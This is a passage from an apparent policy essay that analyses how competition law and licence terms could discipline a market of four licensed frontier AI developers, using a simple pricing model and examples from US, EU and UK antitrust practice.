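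Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only where there is an agreement. The FTC tried to use its own statute against similar behaviour by the four American makers of a lead additive for petrol. The makers announced price increases well in advance and promised each customer the lowest price that any customer got. Other companies had little reason to enter the market, because the government was phasing out leaded petrol. In 1984 an appeals court set aside the FTC's order because the agency had not shown an agreement, an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of a legitimate business reason.

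The EU's rules on agreements also require some kind of contact between the companies. Signalling future prices in public can be enough. In 2016 the Commission accepted promises from 14 container shipping companies to stop announcing planned price increases in a way that might have helped them coordinate. A similar promise from AI developers would make it harder for them to match each other's prices but would not prevent it, because anyone can see the prices on their websites.

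British law can go further by letting the CMA change how a market works after a market investigation, even if no company has broken the law. In 2014 its predecessor found that cement producers were coordinating without an explicit agreement and ordered one of them to sell a plant to a new competitor. Germany gave its competition authority a comparable power in 2023. In a market with four licensed developers, the CMA could order one to sell part of its business or recommend that ministers license a fifth, but it could not issue the licence itself.

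### Slower research

Suppose a research project costs 60 and would lower a developer's unit cost from 20 to 15. A developer that invests alone earns 340 after paying for the research, up from 256. If all four invest, the price falls to 32 and each earns only 229. All four would earn more if nobody invested, but a developer that held back while the others invested would earn only 169.

The developers therefore have a reason to agree to do less research. Competition law can apply to such an agreement, subject to any defences the developers raise. A court or competition authority could end the agreement and, depending on the country, impose fines or award damages, but it could not order the developers to make discoveries faster.

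If each developer slowed down independently, none of the three systems would ordinarily treat that as a violation. The model does not show that fewer developers always do less research, because a company with more customers gains more from an improvement. A single developer protected from rivals would gain 206 from the same cost reduction, compared with 144 for one of four investing alone, although one of four also risks falling behind.

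| Act | Effect in the model | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | Price rises from 36 to 40 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Prohibition |
| Exclusive cloud contract | Price rises to 38.4 | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | End to exclusivity |
| Refusal by one developer | Outside the model | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely without designation | Order to supply |
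| High price | Price stays at 36 | No | Unlikely | Unlikely without designation | Lower price or fine |
| Matching prices | Price rises to as much as 60 | No | Only with contact or collective dominance | Yes, after a market investigation | Changes to the market |
| Agreed cut in research | Price stays at 36 instead of falling to 32 | Yes | Yes | Yes | End to the agreement, fines or damages |
| Separate decisions to do less research | Slower improvement | No | No | Only through a market investigation | Hard to design |

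### Putting competition rules into the licence

A government that restricts entry could write competition rules into the licence from the start. Narechania and Sitaraman prefer rules made in advance because antitrust cases deal with one company at a time and come after the harm. By then the market may be hard to repair. They also point out that AI companies may avoid suing one another, because one company's product often runs on another's model or cloud. A software company with only four possible suppliers would be even more reluctant to sue one of them.

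*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* recommends both that competition authorities keep the market open to challengers and stop a monopoly in models from spreading into the products built on them, and that regulators make up for weaker market discipline. Licensing only four developers would give up much of the first recommendation, so the regulator would have more to do.

The licensing authority could consider competition when it decides how many licences to issue and who gets them. Britain did this in 2000 when it auctioned spectrum for third-generation mobile phones. The country had four network operators, so the government offered five licences and reserved one for a newcomer, which became Three.

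In the model, a fifth AI licence would lower the price from 36 to 33.3. Customers would gain about 174, but the developers together would earn 135 less, before counting the newcomer's training costs. If each developer has a 5% yearly chance of theft, as assumed earlier, the yearly risk of at least one theft would rise from about 19% to 23%. A licensing authority should have to estimate these effects before it refuses a fifth applicant, though the estimates alone would not settle the decision. It should also avoid giving licences to several companies that depend on the same investor or cloud provider.

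A licence could require developers to give similar customers access on similar terms, including customers that compete with the developers' own products. Narechania and Sitaraman would apply such rules to models as well as to cloud computing. They also suggest a common technical interface, so that an application built on one company's model could switch to another's. This would be particularly useful with four licensees, because most of a customer's remaining bargaining power would come from the threat to switch.

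Access rules need active supervision because a developer could formally comply while giving its own applications faster service or earlier access to new models. Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge that customers may be afraid to complain about a company they depend on, so a regulator would need its own tests of speed and quality.

**Separating cloud computing from models.** A licence could forbid cloud providers from owning a frontier developer, and perhaps from holding a large stake in one. The Hepburn Act of 1906 similarly banned American railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves. A railway that sold coal had a reason to give competing coal companies worse service, and a cloud provider with its own model might treat other developers the same way. Narechania and Sitaraman consider separation easier to enforce than equal treatment, because a regulator only has to check which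 businesses a company owns.

Separation would be disruptive because Google would have to part with either its cloud business or its frontier models, and Amazon and Google might have to sell their stakes in Anthropic. It could also raise prices, since a developer that owns its data centres gets computing at cost, whereas an independent cloud provider may add a margin. If that margin raised every developer's unit cost from 20 to 24, the price of AI would rise from 36 to 39.2. Separation would therefore work better with rules on cloud prices or with enough competition between cloud providers. Narechania and Sitaraman also want regulators to consider publicly owned computing, which could give customers an alternative but would not by itself create a fifth licensed developer.

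A regulator could cap the price at 30. The four developers would then sell 70 units between them and earn 175 each before training costs. If training cost each developer 200, they would lose money and might train less capable models. Quality also changes too fast for a simple cap to work well. A developer could obey the cap while giving customers a smaller model or slower answers.

A milder rule would require developers to publish their prices and charge similar customers the same price. This can prevent discrimination but make it easier for developers to match one another's prices. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual companies charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to encourage competition. Prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year, probably because companies could see and match one another's discounts. A regulator of four AI developers could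 avoid this by collecting their contracts confidentially and checking for discrimination itself.

If each licence expired after five years, newcomers could compete for it, much as towns could once replace their electricity company. But a company without a licence may find it hard to prove that it can build a frontier model. The government could let applicants train smaller models and test their security before the licence came up for renewal. It could also stagger the expiry dates so that one of the four licences became available every year or two.

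Renewal must not be automatic. In 1996 Congress stopped requiring American broadcasters to compete with other applicants when their licences expired, which made it much harder for a newcomer to replace an existing station. But a developer with a short licence has less reason to build data centres that take years to pay for themselves. The government could reduce this problem by letting a departing developer sell its data centres to the next licensee.

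The number of licences and how they expire would probably do more for competition than price rules, because they affect who can challenge the existing developers. All these terms depend on a regulator willing to enforce them. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, which summarises a newer study by Korinek and Vipra, warns that such companies could become powerful enough to shape regulation to their benefit.

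### Access and dangerous capabilities

Security officials could object that a duty to supply more customers would also help criminals. A developer that had to accept every customer might give a hacking group the same model it gives a bank. Even honest customers could increase the risk if criminals stole their accounts.

The size of this risk depends on what the developer has to share. If customers use the model over the internet, the developer can monitor them, update its safeguards and close accounts. If it has to hand over the model itself, it loses that control. A duty to share training methods or data could also be riskier than a duty to sell access, because it could help a company build a similar model without safeguards. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that policymakers consider requiring competitors to train shared models while keeping their data separate, and to share some tools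 for filtering data. Those ideas would need a closer security review than a duty to sell access.

A licence could separate the security decision from the commercial one. The regulator would decide which kinds of customer could use a dangerous model, and the developer would have to treat all approved customers fairly. A cybersecurity company that passed the checks could then get access even if it competed with the developer. Narechania and Sitaraman mention a related idea, requiring a licence for anyone using AI at the cloud or model level, but recognise that this could create another entry barrier.

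Keeping the number of suppliers small also creates security risks. With only four developers, a flaw in one model or a sudden withdrawal like the one in June 2026 could affect a quarter of the market at once. A rule that made switching easier would reduce these risks without giving anyone access to a more dangerous model.

### Competition from open and foreign models

The four developers might already face enough competition from models outside the licence. Suppose customers can use an open model that costs 20 to run, and each values it at 15 less than a licensed one. No customer would pay more than 35 for a licensed model, so the price would fall from 36 to 35. The four could not charge 60 even if they acted as a single firm. If the gap in value were 30, the limit would be 50, which would lower the price a cartel could charge but would not affect the price if the four were already competing.

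Narechania and Sitaraman doubted in 2024 that open models could solve the problem. Many open models come with restrictions, and some licences forbid using them to compete with the company that released them. Open models also run on the same chips and clouds as closed ones, so cloud providers can favour their own products. In 2019 Amazon launched a database service based on MongoDB, an open database made by another company. A large company can also use openness to strengthen its position, as Google did with Android. Android attracted developers but left customers with two main kinds of phone.

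Their argument about cloud computing still applies, but their expectation that open models might quickly fall behind has proved less accurate. The strongest open models, which come from Chinese developers, have stayed within months of the best closed models, close enough for much routine office work. Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* described how the Chinese developer DeepSeek surprised American companies by matching or exceeding their performance with a fraction of the resources.

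Older open models offer less protection to customers who need the most capable model available. A bank looking for flaws in its software may need to find them before an attacker with a newer model does. A licensed developer could charge that bank a high price while keeping prices low for ordinary office work. An average price for the whole market would not show this difference.

The licence could also remove this competition. If it covered every frontier model used in the country, businesses could not legally replace a licensed model with an unlicensed foreign or open one of similar ability. The price limit of 35 or 50 would disappear for those uses, although people could still obtain copies illegally. If the licence covered only models above a published danger threshold, open and foreign models below it could still compete for most everyday work.
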